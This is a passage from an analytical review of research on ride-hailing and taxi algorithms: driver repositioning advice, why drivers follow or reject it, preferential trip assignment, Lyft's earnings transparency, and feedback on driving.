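DiDi then recruited about 1,200 drivers in three other cities, with 300 each in City K and City F and 600 in City M. In K and F, the researchers compared the recruits with other drivers who had similar service scores and hours online. Drivers who received advice earned 3.1% more per hour in K and 6.8% more in F. The share of their online time spent serving passengers rose by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively.

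The researchers checked whether these gains could be luck by drawing 5,000 random groups from the comparison drivers. The advised drivers' results fell outside the range that covered 95% of those groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the advised drivers had volunteered, and a driver who earns a reward for each move may take fewer breaks while online, which could raise income per hour whether or not the destinations are good.

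City M had a better comparison group because DiDi chose it at random from drivers who had also shown interest in taking part. The paper's text reports no percentage gain for M, only that the difference in individual drivers' incomes was larger in F and M than in K.

Guided cars were about 1% of all vehicles in K and F and 11% in M. At 1%, crowding is a small problem, and other drivers would hardly notice any fares they lost to the guided cars. The results therefore do not show how much drivers would gain if a platform advised all of them.

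### A taxi trial in Singapore

*Taxis strike back* (Cheng, Jha and Rajendram, 2018) tested a similar system with 361 taxi drivers in Singapore. The system used live locations from nearly all of the country's roughly 24,000 taxis. One model estimated the chance of finding a passenger on each street from how long ago an empty taxi had last passed. Another planned moves for the whole fleet over the next 30 minutes, accounting for taxis that did not use the app, and updated the plan every minute.

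Drivers who used the app for at least four hours in a month received S$100. They could earn up to S$100 more by following its guidance for an average of one to two hours a day. The researchers counted a driver as following the guidance while the taxi was inside the recommended area or getting closer to it. They classed a trip as guided if the driver had followed the guidance for at least 60% of the time spent looking for that passenger.

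Drivers searched for an average of 7.33 minutes before guided trips, about 22% less than the 9.34 minutes before other trips. The gap was largest between midnight and 6am, at 10.7 minutes against 15.6. Guided trips were less common at night, when searches take longest. If they had been spread over the day like the other trips, the overall gap would have been about 18%.

Only 7,158 of the 558,405 trips (1.3%) were guided, and 44 drivers made 94% of the guided trips. The total includes trips made while the app was off, so 1.3% is not a compliance rate. The total probably also includes trips outside the paid month, since it averages more than 1,500 trips per driver. Even so, most of the drivers made little use of the guidance.

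The 60% rule also makes the guidance look better than it was, because it puts some of the guidance's failures in the comparison group. Suppose a driver will follow the guidance for only six minutes. If a passenger appears after six minutes, the driver has followed it for the whole search, and the trip counts as guided. If a passenger appears only after 15 minutes, the driver has followed it for 40% of the search, and the trip counts as unguided.

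A further analysis of trips with at least some compliance shows signs of this problem. The fitted line predicts a search of about 21 minutes when a driver followed the guidance 20% of the time, more than twice the average for unguided trips. This is probably because long searches give drivers more time to both follow the guidance and abandon it, since following it briefly is unlikely to double the length of a search.

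A driver who disliked a suggestion could keep driving and get a new one, according to Channel News Asia's *Shortening the waiting time for your cab with a driver guidance system* (2019). The app did not ask drivers to accept or decline suggestions, so a driver might ignore three, agree with the fourth, and be counted as following it.

The project's own page, *Driver Guidance System (DGS) for Taxi Drivers*, reports a 34% reduction in search time in the full trial with 500 drivers. It also describes a test in Tokyo in April 2020, during the pandemic, in which 29 specially hired drivers spent 12% less time without passengers than ordinary drivers. Neither comparison was randomized, so both results could partly reflect who followed the guidance or who the drivers were.

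Giving drivers information alone may also help. *Driver Guidance System (DGS) for Taxi Drivers* summarises a natural experiment by Sumit Agarwal, Shih-Fen Cheng and colleagues (2025) at Singapore's Changi Airport, which installed boards showing taxi queues and flight arrivals. The boards cut drivers' waiting time by about 11% and raised daily earnings by US$3.70 for taxis that served the airport. This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of guided and unguided trips, but drivers still chose their own destinations.

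### Planning for drivers who refuse

DiDi's algorithm assumed that drivers would carry out every suggested move. As a simple improvement, its researchers proposed reducing a move's value by the chance that the driver would reject it. *i-Rebalance* (2024) used a study of 99 drivers to estimate how they decide whether to accept a move, then tested its planning method in a simulation with 500 taxis from Chengdu.

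Brar, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty*, a paper they have since revised, also allow for where a driver will go after refusing. If μ is the chance that the driver follows advice and *L* is the chance that a driver who refuses will choose a particular area anyway, then

chance of arriving there = μ + (1 − μ)*L* if the app recommends the area, and (1 − μ)*L* if it recommends another.

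Suppose a driver follows advice 60% of the time and otherwise goes to the station 25% of the time. The driver then has a 70% chance of going to the station if the app recommends it and a 10% chance if the app recommends somewhere else. If ten passengers are waiting and the app sends ten such drivers, only seven will arrive on average, and usually between five and nine. The planner is therefore designed to match the *expected* number of arrivals to demand and to give priority to drivers whose response is easier to predict.

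In this model, a driver also becomes more likely to follow recommendations after following one and getting a passenger, and less likely after following one and staying empty. The researchers tested the method with 3,000 simulated taxis, using data from New York. The table shows how many more or fewer trips the taxis served with advice than without it.

| Advice | Willingness to follow fixed | Willingness changes with results |
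|---|---|---|
| Send drivers greedily to busy areas | −33,615 | +2,073 |
| Best earlier method | +148,253 | +160,148 |
| Plan for refusals | +188,977 | +202,947 |

Sending drivers to busy areas did damage when drivers kept following the advice regardless of results. When they could lose confidence in the advice, they followed it less, and nearly all the damage disappeared. A platform that paid drivers to keep following it would have removed this protection.

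The 26.7% improvement in "served demand" reported in the abstract compares gains over giving no advice. The method that plans for refusals had a gain 26.7% larger than that of the best earlier method. It served about 43,000 more trips than that method, which is much less than 26.7% of all trips. Allowing for refusals does not guarantee better advice, since another earlier method that allows for them did worse than the best method that does not. The simulated drivers changed their minds in the way the planner assumed, whereas real drivers refuse for many other reasons, such as wanting to go home.

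In *Mean-Field Control of Adherence in Participation-Coupled Vehicle Rebalancing Systems*, Brar, Su and colleagues (2026) found that if a platform pushes its recommendations harder, more drivers go out and compete for the same passengers, so fewer of them get a trip and their trust falls. In the long run, the share of drivers willing to follow the recommendations settles at the share of outings that end in a trip.

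Suppose there are 100 drivers and about 50 requests per period, and drivers who aren't following the platform go out 30% of the time. If the platform recommends that 60% of drivers go out each period, the model settles with about 56 drivers out, 49 trips, and 87% of drivers willing to follow. If it recommends that everyone go out, about 76 drivers do, but the 20 extra drivers add only one trip, for a total of 50, and the share willing to follow drops to 66%.

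The paper proves that a platform that keeps its level of recommendation constant cannot, in general, maximise both trips and drivers' willingness to follow its recommendations. It proposes setting a minimum for willingness and recommending as strongly as that minimum allows. The result is theoretical and assumes that drivers judge advice only by whether they got a passenger. Even so, it shows why a platform that is paid per trip might want more cars on the road than drivers would.

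### What moving costs the driver

A driver's hourly income can rise while profit falls, because driving to a suggested location uses fuel. If fuel costs a fifth of a driver's income, using 13% more fuel cancels out a 2.6% rise in income.

A study of food delivery, where conditions differ from ride-hailing, suggests that travelling between orders may cost drivers much more than fuel. *Unraveling the Implications of Silent Labor Time (SLT) in the Gig Economy* used data from a large Asian platform whose drivers travelled an average of 2.6 km between finishing one order and getting the next. Each extra kilometre reduced the number of orders in the following hour by 5.4%, delivery speed by 2.7% and earnings by 14.8%. The study attributes this to drivers saving their energy on later deliveries after putting effort into searching.

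Simply comparing drivers who travelled different distances would be misleading, since drivers may travel further because business is already slow. The study therefore predicted each driver's distance from how far colleagues had typically travelled after deliveries in the same area, using data up to the previous day. This works only if the area affects later earnings solely through the distance travelled. That is doubtful, because colleagues probably travel furthest from areas with few restaurants nearby, and a driver who ends up in one may earn little in the next hour even without moving. Unless the analysis fully accounts for this, it will overstate the harm from travelling further.

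The size of the fall in earnings also raises doubts about tiredness as the main explanation. If orders fell by 5.4% and earnings by 14.8%, drivers earned about 10% less per order. Pay on this platform depends on the distance from the restaurant to the customer, so drivers were probably making shorter deliveries. Tired drivers might decline long deliveries, but the location could also explain the shorter distances. The study cites earlier work by Allon and colleagues, whose model suggested that relocating improves drivers' earnings.

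These drivers chose their own moves, so the results do not show that following an algorithm's advice lowers income. Moves to areas that were short of drivers, or that the driver knew well, did less harm. The most harmful moves were to unfamiliar areas that already had enough drivers. Advice like DiDi's is designed to keep drivers away from oversupplied areas, but it may still send them to places they do not know.

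## Why drivers follow or reject location advice

A driver who rejects location advice may be making a mistake, or may have noticed that the advice benefits the platform more than the driver. It is hard to tell which, because a platform can record where drivers go but not what they would have earned elsewhere. DiDi's trials don't help much in separating these explanations, since DiDi paid drivers to make the recommended moves.

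### Local experience and other drivers

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion*, the study of system-wide advice on a large Asian platform. It combined detailed records of drivers' tasks with driver surveys and found that drivers often resisted the advice. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time, or when other drivers were doing something else.

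Neither result proves that drivers were wrong. A recommendation that contradicts a driver's experience is probably also more likely to be a bad one, so some of these refusals may have been sensible. Liu, Tang and colleagues studied what led drivers to adopt advice they already had. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview by the journal's guest editors, contrasts their study with experiments that randomised access to AI.

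The more experience drivers have of an area, the more weight they should give it relative to the app's forecast. Suppose hourly earnings in an area on Friday evenings typically vary by 40 yuan from one week to the next, and the app's forecast of the average is typically off by 10 yuan. A driver who has worked there on four Fridays knows the average only to within about 20 yuan, so the best estimate gives the driver's own average a weight of 20% and the app's forecast 80%. After 64 Fridays, the driver's average is typically off by only 5 yuan, and the weights are reversed.

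People may not adjust their weights in this way. The guest editors describe three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on predicting demand. Participants gave the algorithm's forecast about the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. The participants were not choosing where to drive, but a platform could easily try this by telling drivers whether a forecast accounts for a concert that night.

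Copying other drivers is riskier than copying other diners. A full restaurant suggests that the food is good, and there is usually enough for one more person. Cars heading for a station may suggest that a train is due, but each car will take a passenger, which leaves fewer for the drivers who follow. An algorithm that spreads cars across a city has to send some drivers away from the crowd, so drivers who follow each other will tend to reject its advice when it is most important that they accept it.

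Drivers copied each other more when they were uncertain, according to a summary of *Algorithm Aversion*. More experienced drivers and those who had seen good results from the algorithm copied others less and were more willing to take its advice. Good results may have persuaded these drivers to trust the algorithm. The algorithm may also have given better advice where they drove, which would explain why they were more willing to take it.

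### Whose mistake is a refusal?

Following advice can cost a driver money even when the advice is good for everyone else. Suppose 10 passengers are waiting at a station and 12 cars are on their way. The app advises a 13th driver to go to a suburb with no cars, where there is a 60% chance of one request. Both places are equally far away, and the driver keeps $15 of each $20 fare.

If the driver rejects the advice and goes to the station, 13 cars compete for ten passengers. The driver has a 77% chance of a trip and can expect to earn $11.54, which is $2.54 more than the $9 expected in the suburb.

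However, all ten passengers at the station would get a car without this driver, who would only take trips from the other 12 drivers. If the driver goes to the suburb, those 12 can expect to earn $11.54 more in total, and the platform can expect another $3 in commission. A passenger in the suburb may also get a ride that no other driver would have provided. Refusing is therefore a corrective override if the goal is to raise the driver's income, but a harmful one if the goal is to serve as many passengers as possible.

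The platform can argue that drivers as a group would benefit from following the advice. In the example, their combined earnings rise by $9 if the thirteenth driver goes to the suburb. If drivers took turns making this sacrifice, each could earn more in the long run than if they all crowded into the station.

A driver sent to the suburbs cannot check whether other drivers are taking their turns there. An algorithm that learns who usually complies might keep sending the same people, who would earn less so that others could earn more. Drivers also pay for their own fuel. An employee might reasonably accept a worse shift for the good of the company, but Lee, Kusbit and colleagues note in *Working with Machines* that Uber and Lyft treated their drivers as independent contractors who controlled where and when they worked. It is hard to see why such a driver should give up income unless the company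 asks openly or pays for it.

A bonus could resolve the conflict, but the platform may have little reason to offer a large one. In this example, any amount between $2.54 and $3 would leave both the driver and the platform better off. The range is narrow because most of the benefit goes to the other 12 drivers, who contribute nothing to the bonus. If reaching the suburb cost 50 cents more in fuel, the platform's extra commission would no longer cover the driver's loss, even though drivers as a group would still gain.

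A driver who rejects advice to go to a suburb, believing from experience that it pays badly, may be stubborn or may have correctly worked out that the advice benefits someone else. "Aversion" is misleading in the second case, because following the advice would not have improved the driver's own result. The two main findings of *Algorithm Aversion* do not directly measure this conflict between the advice and the driver's interests.

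### The price of a less preferred area

*i-Rebalance* (2024) estimated how much extra income a driver needs to accept a less attractive destination. The researchers ordered DiDi rides at 11 places in a Chinese city and interviewed the drivers who arrived. They used answers from 99 drivers, each paid 12 yuan.

Each driver saw three maps and imagined being in the middle of each with an empty car. The driver ranked nine areas, including the current one, as places to go next. The interviewer then recommended one of the nine at random, gave an expected income between 6 and 16, and asked whether the driver would accept. Drivers answered ten such questions for each map, for a total of 2,970 decisions.

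The researchers fitted a logistic model, which turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = −1.31 − 0.44*r* + 0.29*m* + 2.17*o*.

Here *r* is the area's place in the driver's ranking, with 1 for the favourite, and *m* is the expected income, presumably in yuan. The researchers call *o* obedience, and it is the driver's own estimate of how often they accept the platform's repositioning instructions. It seems to run from 0 for never to 1 for always, because on a five-point scale the model would predict that most drivers accept almost everything, and *r* and *m* would make little difference.

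Suppose a driver says they accept half of the platform's instructions. If the app recommends the driver's third-choice location with an expected income of 10 yuan, the score is −1.31 − 1.32 + 2.90 + 1.09 = 1.36, and the chance of accepting is about 79%. For the driver's seventh choice at the same income, the score falls to −0.40 and the chance to 40%. Raising the expected income to 16 yuan brings the chance back to 79%.

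One step down the ranking therefore offsets about 1.5 yuan of income (0.44 ÷ 0.29), or a tenth of the 14.6 yuan these drivers reported earning on an average ride. The difference between a driver who never accepts instructions and one who always does is equivalent to about 7.5 yuan, or five steps. But obedience explains little, because it only means that drivers who usually accept advice are likely to accept it again.

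The ranking mattered even though the interviewer had told drivers what they could expect to earn. A driver who cared only about money and believed the figure would have had no reason to consider the ranking. Either the drivers had other reasons to prefer some areas, such as knowing the streets or being close to home, or they did not fully believe the stated income. The second explanation would fit the finding that drivers reject advice that contradicts their experience.

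The exchange rate of 1.5 yuan is only a rough guide to real behaviour. The choices were hypothetical, and a driver in an interview may agree to a trip across town more readily than one who is tired and paying for fuel. The model also classified only 76% of the answers correctly.

### More acceptance, slightly more income

The researchers then used the acceptance model in their simulation of Chengdu taxis. Their method advises drivers one at a time and takes each driver's preferences into account. The table compares it with some of the alternatives they tested.

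| Advice | Recommendations accepted | Drivers' total income compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|
| A random neighbouring area | 48% | +3.0% |
| The neighbouring area with the greatest demand | 45% | +1.8% |
| Idle cars divided among areas in set proportions | 23% | +2.6% |
| Busy areas that most drivers like | 66% | +9.0% |
| Personalised advice | 84% | +10.0% |

Drivers accepted personalised advice far more often than any other kind, but it raised their income by only one percentage point more than advice based on what most drivers like. Advice that divided cars among areas in set proportions earned drivers more than advice that sent them to the busiest area, even though they accepted it half as often. An app can raise acceptance by recommending places where drivers are likely to go anyway.

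The abstract of *i-Rebalance* reports a 38.07% improvement in acceptance. This is the difference in percentage points between the acceptance rate for the personalised method and the average for seven other kinds of advice, one of which was random. The personalised method beat the best of the seven by 18 points. All these gains come from simulations in which drivers accepted or refused advice according to the formula that the researchers had fitted to the interviews.

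Advising one driver at a time may also be difficult in practice. The method waits for each driver's answer before advising the next, and Brar and colleagues object that drivers may not respond immediately. This may not matter much, because the method gains little from putting drivers in the right order. With a random order, income in the simulation still rose by 9.8%.

### Surge pay and distance

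American drivers gave similar answers about money and distance in a larger survey. Ashkrof, Homem de Almeida Correia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, asked 576 Uber and Lyft drivers to imagine they had just dropped off a passenger and to choose whether to wait nearby, drive to an area with surge pricing, drive to a high-demand area with normal fares, or follow their own instincts. The researchers varied details such as the surge bonus, the driving time and whether parking was available.

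Each extra dollar of surge pay raised the odds of choosing the surge area over any one of the other options by about 19%, and each extra ten minutes of driving lowered them by about 18%. Drivers therefore wanted about 11 cents for each extra minute, or less than $7 an hour. This seems too little, especially as a driver who reaches a surge area may not get a surge fare. Respondents to the online questionnaire did not have to pay for fuel, so real drivers are probably more reluctant to travel than these figures suggest.

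In a second set of questions, the researchers added a guaranteed bonus for driving to the high-demand area. They report that drivers responded about 60% more strongly to a dollar of this bonus than to a dollar of surge pay, and attribute the difference to the guarantee. That explanation makes sense, but the difference shrank to about 7% once their model also included drivers' characteristics, such as satisfaction with the platform and usual acceptance rate.

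Drivers were also more willing to go to recommended areas if the imaginary shift had already included many trips. Ashkrof and colleagues suggest that a good shift builds trust in the platform, but these trips never took place, so they could not have built any trust. Drivers may instead have assumed that a day with 14 trips was a busy one, on which they were likely to find a passenger in a high-demand area.

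In the American study, drivers with less than a year's experience were less inclined to wait or to cruise on their own, and more inclined to go where the app directed them. On the Asian platform, experience made drivers more willing to take advice. The studies looked at different kinds of advice, which may explain the apparent conflict. A demand map is useful to newcomers who don't know the city, while individual advice to go against the crowd may appeal more to drivers confident enough to do so. The American result is also weak, since the difference between new and experienced drivers almost disappeared in the second set of questions.

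Even the best model fitted drivers' answers only slightly better than assuming that they picked among the four options at random (a rho-square of 0.08, where 0 means no better and 1 means a perfect fit). A platform that used these results to predict an individual driver's next choice would often be wrong.

### When earnings miss the estimate

Drivers can also lose trust in advice from a source that has no reason to steer them. *Missing Pieces* tested a scheduling tool, built by university researchers, that recommended when to work but not where. The tool averaged past earnings for each hour of the week in four American cities, then picked the highest-earning hours when the driver was available. The 51 participants, who drove passengers or made deliveries, were supposed to use it for seven days within two weeks, and 33 finished.

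After each day, drivers reported how much they trusted the tool, how their earnings compared with its estimate, and whether they meant to rely on it the next day. On the first day, drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the estimate rated their trust about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than other drivers did. This gap had closed by about the fifth day, perhaps because the most disappointed drivers had stopped taking part. Among drivers with the same level of trust, those who had matched or beaten the estimate were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool.

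The researchers describe this as an effect of perceived accuracy, but they counted an estimate of $100 as accurate if the driver earned $200. They measured something closer to whether drivers were disappointed. A platform might therefore be tempted to win trust with low estimates, but this could backfire. One driver told the researchers that he ignored the schedule for hours when he thought the tool was underestimating his earnings.

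Participants saw the estimates in one of four forms. The table shows how much they trusted the tool before using it, and the modelled chance that they would keep relying on it after a day when they earned less than they had expected and less than the tool had estimated.

| What the driver saw | Initial trust (out of 5) | Continued reliance after a disappointing day |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the week | 3.3 | 32% |
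| Average for each day | 3.6 | 60% |
| Range from a bad week to a good one | 4.2 | 50% |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.4 | 59% |

The cautious wording described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn. Ranges raised initial trust, but the cautious wording cancelled the gain. Yet drivers who saw the cautious wording were more likely to continue than those who saw only a weekly average. The cautious wording may lead drivers to expect less at the start and so give up less easily after a bad day.

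This explanation is appealing, but each form had only about a dozen users, and the researchers made many comparisons. They also counted drivers who didn't complete the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, though drivers could miss the survey for unrelated reasons. The results are better used as ideas to test in a larger trial than as advice on how to word an app.

Interviews with seven participants show that people can read the same information differently. One driver became keener on the schedule after his earnings rose 20–30%. Another lost trust because the low end of the range seemed impossibly low to him, although the cautious wording was meant to show that the estimate applied to drivers in general.

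### Suspicion of the platform

Drivers may question a platform's motives as well as the accuracy of its advice. Ashkrof, Homem de Almeida Correia and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding ride-sourcing drivers' behaviour and preferences*, held three focus groups with 16 Uber drivers in Amsterdam in July 2019. The drivers named misleading guidance as one of the system's main drawbacks. Some, especially experienced drivers, believed that Uber did not show surge and high-demand areas in real time because it wanted to move drivers to particular places.

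In interviews with Lee and colleagues, American drivers described the experience behind such suspicions. More than half of the 21 drivers said surge information did not influence them. Surge areas appeared and vanished quickly, sometimes within seconds. Drivers who reached one might get no request, or a request from outside the area at the normal fare. One driver who had lived in his city for 35 years said of the surge areas, "I ignore them for the most part, because I'm from here."

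A surge that disappears by the time a driver arrives is weak evidence that the platform deceived them. If an area is short of ten cars and ten drivers get there first, the eleventh finds normal fares even though the map was accurate and brought in the cars the platform wanted. The eleventh driver can't tell this from a false surge, and either way learns that the map is a poor guide to what they will earn.

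Drivers have few ways of finding out which it was. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study, concluded that Uber exercised significant indirect control over its drivers and could do so because of differences in information and power. The platform has data on how many cars it has directed to an area, while each driver knows only about their own. Drivers in Lee and colleagues' study asked questions in online forums, where they got useful tips on improving passenger ratings but mostly sympathy and jokes when they asked about surge pricing.

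Drivers who distrust a platform may still follow its advice. For *When Your Boss is a Computer Program*, Cameron interviewed 100 ride-hailing drivers, followed them over three years and drove for ride-hailing companies herself for two. She found that drivers followed or refused an app's nudges according to their own interests. On this account, a driver who thinks the platform is selfish will still go to the airport if the work there pays. *Negotiating Control*, a study of DiDi drivers in Xi'an, China, similarly describes drivers who try to manipulate dynamic pricing and support each other through informal groups on WeChat, a messaging app.

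Drivers also reject location advice for reasons other than money or trust. Some of the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed did not pursue surge pricing because they thought it was unfair to passengers. Others drove mainly to meet people. Better forecasts would not change these drivers' minds, and it would be odd to count their choices as errors.

Interviews show what drivers believe, but they are a poor measure of how much those beliefs affect where drivers go. Many interviewed drivers said they ignored Uber's surge map, but when an outage hid the map from some drivers, their movements suggested that it normally had a real influence. To distinguish distrust from indifference, a platform could guarantee a random group of drivers the displayed bonus if they set out while it was on the screen. If those drivers went to surge areas much more often than drivers offered the same amount without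 a guarantee, unreliable pay would be a large part of why drivers reject the advice.

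## Trip offers, automatic dispatch and road safety

A driver who ignores a suggested waiting place can still find passengers elsewhere, but a driver who declines a trip offer loses that trip. Software chooses the driver before the offer appears. Ride-hailing platforms have largely replaced the human dispatchers who used to send taxis to callers, so the driver is usually the only person other than the passenger who can disagree with a match. There is little evidence on dispatchers who override ride-hailing software, whereas a large trial recorded how emergency-call dispatchers responded to warnings.

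### What the driver can still decide

A driver can accept an offer, decline it, cancel after accepting, or log off. The right to decline is more useful when the offer shows the fare and destination. Suppose half of a driver's offers pay $30 an hour, counting the drive to the passenger, and the other half pay $12. A driver who sees the fare and destination can turn down the bad ones. If the app hides these details, the driver can't tell which offers are better, and declining some at random only adds waiting time. A short time limit can have the same effect, because a driver in traffic may not be able to read the details before the offer expires.

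Rewards for accepting offers also affect whether drivers refuse a trip. Suppose a platform pays a weekly bonus of $40 to drivers who accept at least 90 of 100 offers. The first ten refusals don't affect the bonus, but the eleventh costs the driver $40, which is more than most trips pay. A driver who has already refused ten offers will accept almost any other offer that week.

Refusing an offer can also affect later ones. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) cites news coverage reporting that workers for the food-delivery app DoorDash may stop receiving requests after declining a long-distance delivery. A worker who expects this will accept some bad orders to keep receiving good ones.

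### The price of logging off

Chen and colleagues' own data come from a leading ride-hailing platform in Asia, which they do not name. Its software usually offers a trip to drivers within three kilometres and gives priority to those with higher scores. A driver's score is the total number of points earned in the past 30 days. Drivers earn points for the hours they spend carrying passengers, and earn more when the platform wants more cars.

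Drivers can see their score, the formula used to calculate it and their rank. One driver's screen showed 236.6 points, a higher score than 66% of drivers in the city had. At the average of 0.3 points per trip, earning that many points takes about 790 trips, or 26 a day for 30 days without a day off.

Favoured drivers earned 8% more per hour, although everyone had the same fare schedule. They got more requests and waited less for each one, and their passengers cancelled less often. Chen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including that favoured drivers chose better areas or drove faster.

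The 8% difference applies to every hour a driver works. Suppose a driver earns $30 an hour for 40 hours a week, or $1,200. Working ten more hours in the middle of the day would give the driver priority and raise the hourly rate to $32.40, for a weekly total of $1,620. The extra ten hours would bring in $420, or $42 an hour, although passengers pay no more at that time of day. The driver can still log off at noon, but would then earn less in the evening.

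Chen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate the effects of removing preferential assignment. If fares stayed the same, too few drivers would work during most hours, and the platform's revenue would fall by 12%. If the platform could adjust fares, it would raise them by about 8%. Roughly another 10% of drivers would switch to flexible schedules and be 3.5% better off. Drivers from outside the city would be worse off, because they tend to work long hours anyway. These are model predictions, and nobody has observed the platform without preferential assignment, but they suggest that it helps some drivers and hurts others.

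### What better matching is worth

The simplest way to assign trips is to send each passenger the nearest free driver, but this can increase total pickup time. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) give an example from Lyft in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. Driver A is three minutes from the first passenger and driver B is two. A second passenger, ten minutes from A and five from B, then requests a ride. If B has already gone to the first passenger, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to the first passenger and B to the second takes eight. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and matches them together.

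Lyft's newer algorithm also estimates how much a driver is likely to earn after a trip, much as DiDi's repositioning software puts a value on each part of a city. Lyft switched between the old and new algorithms for weeks in most of its markets. Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, estimate that the new one lets drivers serve millions more riders and brings in over $30 million more revenue each year. Lyft handles hundreds of millions of trips a year, so the improvement is probably around 1%.

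DiDi published more detailed results. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe an algorithm that rates each possible match roughly as follows:

rating = chance of completion × (fare + value of ending up at the destination − penalty for a long pickup).

The algorithm puts each term in the brackets on a common scale and gives it a weight. The chance of completion matters because a driver who sets off for a trip that someone then cancels earns nothing and misses other requests. Suppose one driver has a bracketed total of 0.7 and a 60% chance of completing the trip, while another has a total of 0.5 and a 90% chance. Multiplying the two figures gives ratings of 0.42 and 0.45, so the second driver gets the offer. If the completion prediction uses drivers' past refusals, a driver who often declines airport trips may stop receiving offers for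 them without any formal penalty.

For two weeks in five cities, DiDi alternated every three hours between this new algorithm and one that mainly looked for short pickups. The table shows the change under the new algorithm.

| City | Requests (millions) | Total driver income | Share of requests accepted | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 | +2.0% | +0.1% | +0.3% |
| II | 6.1 | +1.3% | +0.5% | +0.7% |
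| IV | 1.0 | +0.3% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| V | 0.5 | −0.7% | −0.9% | −0.8% |
| VI | 0.2 | +0.1% | −0.3% | −1.1% |
| Weighted average | | +1.3% | +0.3% | +0.4% |

The 1.3% average gain in income comes almost entirely from the two largest cities, which had 86% of the requests. If each city counted equally, the gain would be about 0.6%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps less in small cities, where drivers and requests are sparse. They may be right, but the table gives no margins of error, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

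Income rose about three times as much as completed requests did, so the algorithm seems to have worked mostly by favouring more valuable trips. Some of those trips were probably longer and used more fuel, so drivers' profit may have risen by less than 1.3%. But the test may understate the gain, because a driver whom the new algorithm sends to a busy area may benefit after the old one has taken over again.

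DiDi later used the algorithm throughout one large city. A comparison with other cities suggests that one major performance measure improved by 5.3%. This is weaker evidence than the alternating test because other things may have changed in that city at the same time.

### When Lyft showed drivers what passengers paid

In February 2024, Lyft began to show drivers in its major markets how much the passenger had paid for each ride, how much went to outside fees, and how much Lyft kept. At the same time, it guaranteed drivers at least 70% of their passengers' payments each week, after those fees. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies what changed afterwards, using data on 47 million rides in the Los Angeles market and two neighbouring markets.

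Li and colleagues estimate that drivers worked between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours for Lyft, depending on the method. Drivers also seemed to become choosier. Passengers waited about 2% longer for a pickup, and the rate at which drivers cancelled accepted trips rose by 0.6%. The share of trips from high-demand areas rose by 17% and the share at peak hours by 7%. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers used the new information to pick more profitable places and trips.

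A less interesting explanation is that drivers started working in more weeks. The published averages imply that weeks without any driving count as zeros, so a driver who works in more weeks will seem to cancel more and to take a larger share of trips from busy areas, even if a typical working week is the same as before. Drivers averaged 5.2 active hours a week and had a passenger for 3.8 of them, or 73%, but the weekly percentages average only 34%, which makes sense if more than half the weeks are zeros. The zeros also lower the average cancellation rate, which is 3.2% of accepted trips but was probably about 7% in weeks when drivers worked.

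This problem is made worse because Lyft added drivers to the scheme as soon as they finished a trip in Los Angeles. They were therefore all working in the week of the launch, while some drivers in the comparison group may not have been. The lowest estimate, 8.6%, compares 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers with themselves a year earlier. It is probably the most believable, though these drivers also had to be working in launch week.

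It is also hard to tell whether the guarantee or the information caused the increase in hours. Drivers who had always received more than 70% of passengers' payments gained little from the guarantee, but they still increased their hours by 31%, compared with 42% for the others. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the information had its own effect. But a guarantee can reassure drivers who have never needed it, and both figures come from the method most exposed to the problems above.

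Even if the information did matter, the breakdown seems to describe rides that drivers have already given. Drivers can use it to learn which kinds of trip pay well. Showing them the fare and destination before they accept would help them more directly, and might lead them to refuse more trips.

### Choosing from a list: a food-delivery experiment

A platform could let workers choose among several jobs instead of offering one at a time. Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, tested this in food delivery with one of Asia's largest riders' unions. They randomly assigned riders to take orders the algorithm imposed, choose from a list it recommended, or work without it.

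Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those with imposed orders but made more profit, according to Kyung's summary of *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker*. They also reported feeling more autonomous and proficient than either of the other groups. The summary gives no figures, so the gain could be small.

The profit measure may also overstate the benefit of the list. The researchers measured profit per distance travelled, which leaves out time. Suppose a rider with imposed orders makes $1.00 per kilometre and covers 15 km an hour, while one who chooses makes $1.10 but covers only 13 km. The second rider earns more per kilometre but less per hour ($14.30 against $15). Riders might still prefer the list, since they use less fuel and have more control over their work. Union members may value that control more than other riders do. Ride-hailing passengers may also be less willing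 to wait while drivers look through a list.

### Feedback on driving

Platforms also use drivers' phones to measure how they drive. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) studied this at Uber in Chicago in early 2017. The app recorded location and speed every two seconds. Uber could use these data and the phone's motion sensor to detect hard braking, fast acceleration, unusual speed for the street, and drivers holding their phones.

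Athey and colleagues combined these measures into a score that predicts how a passenger would rate the driving. Passengers preferred smooth driving at a steady, moderate speed and drivers who left their phones alone. The score is therefore a reasonable sign of safety, but it measures what passengers like, so a driver could raise it without becoming less likely to crash.

All drivers already received a short weekly report on their driving. Uber then gave a random group a dashboard with details of individual trips and stretches within each trip. Over about 4.3 million trips, access to the dashboard raised the average driving score by 0.0002, an effect that is only weakly significant. The difference in score between UberX, Uber's standard service, and taxis booked through Uber is more than ten times as large (about 0.0025). Drivers who had used the dashboard in the previous week improved by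 an estimated 0.0008, which suggests that the average effect was small largely because many drivers didn't use the dashboard.

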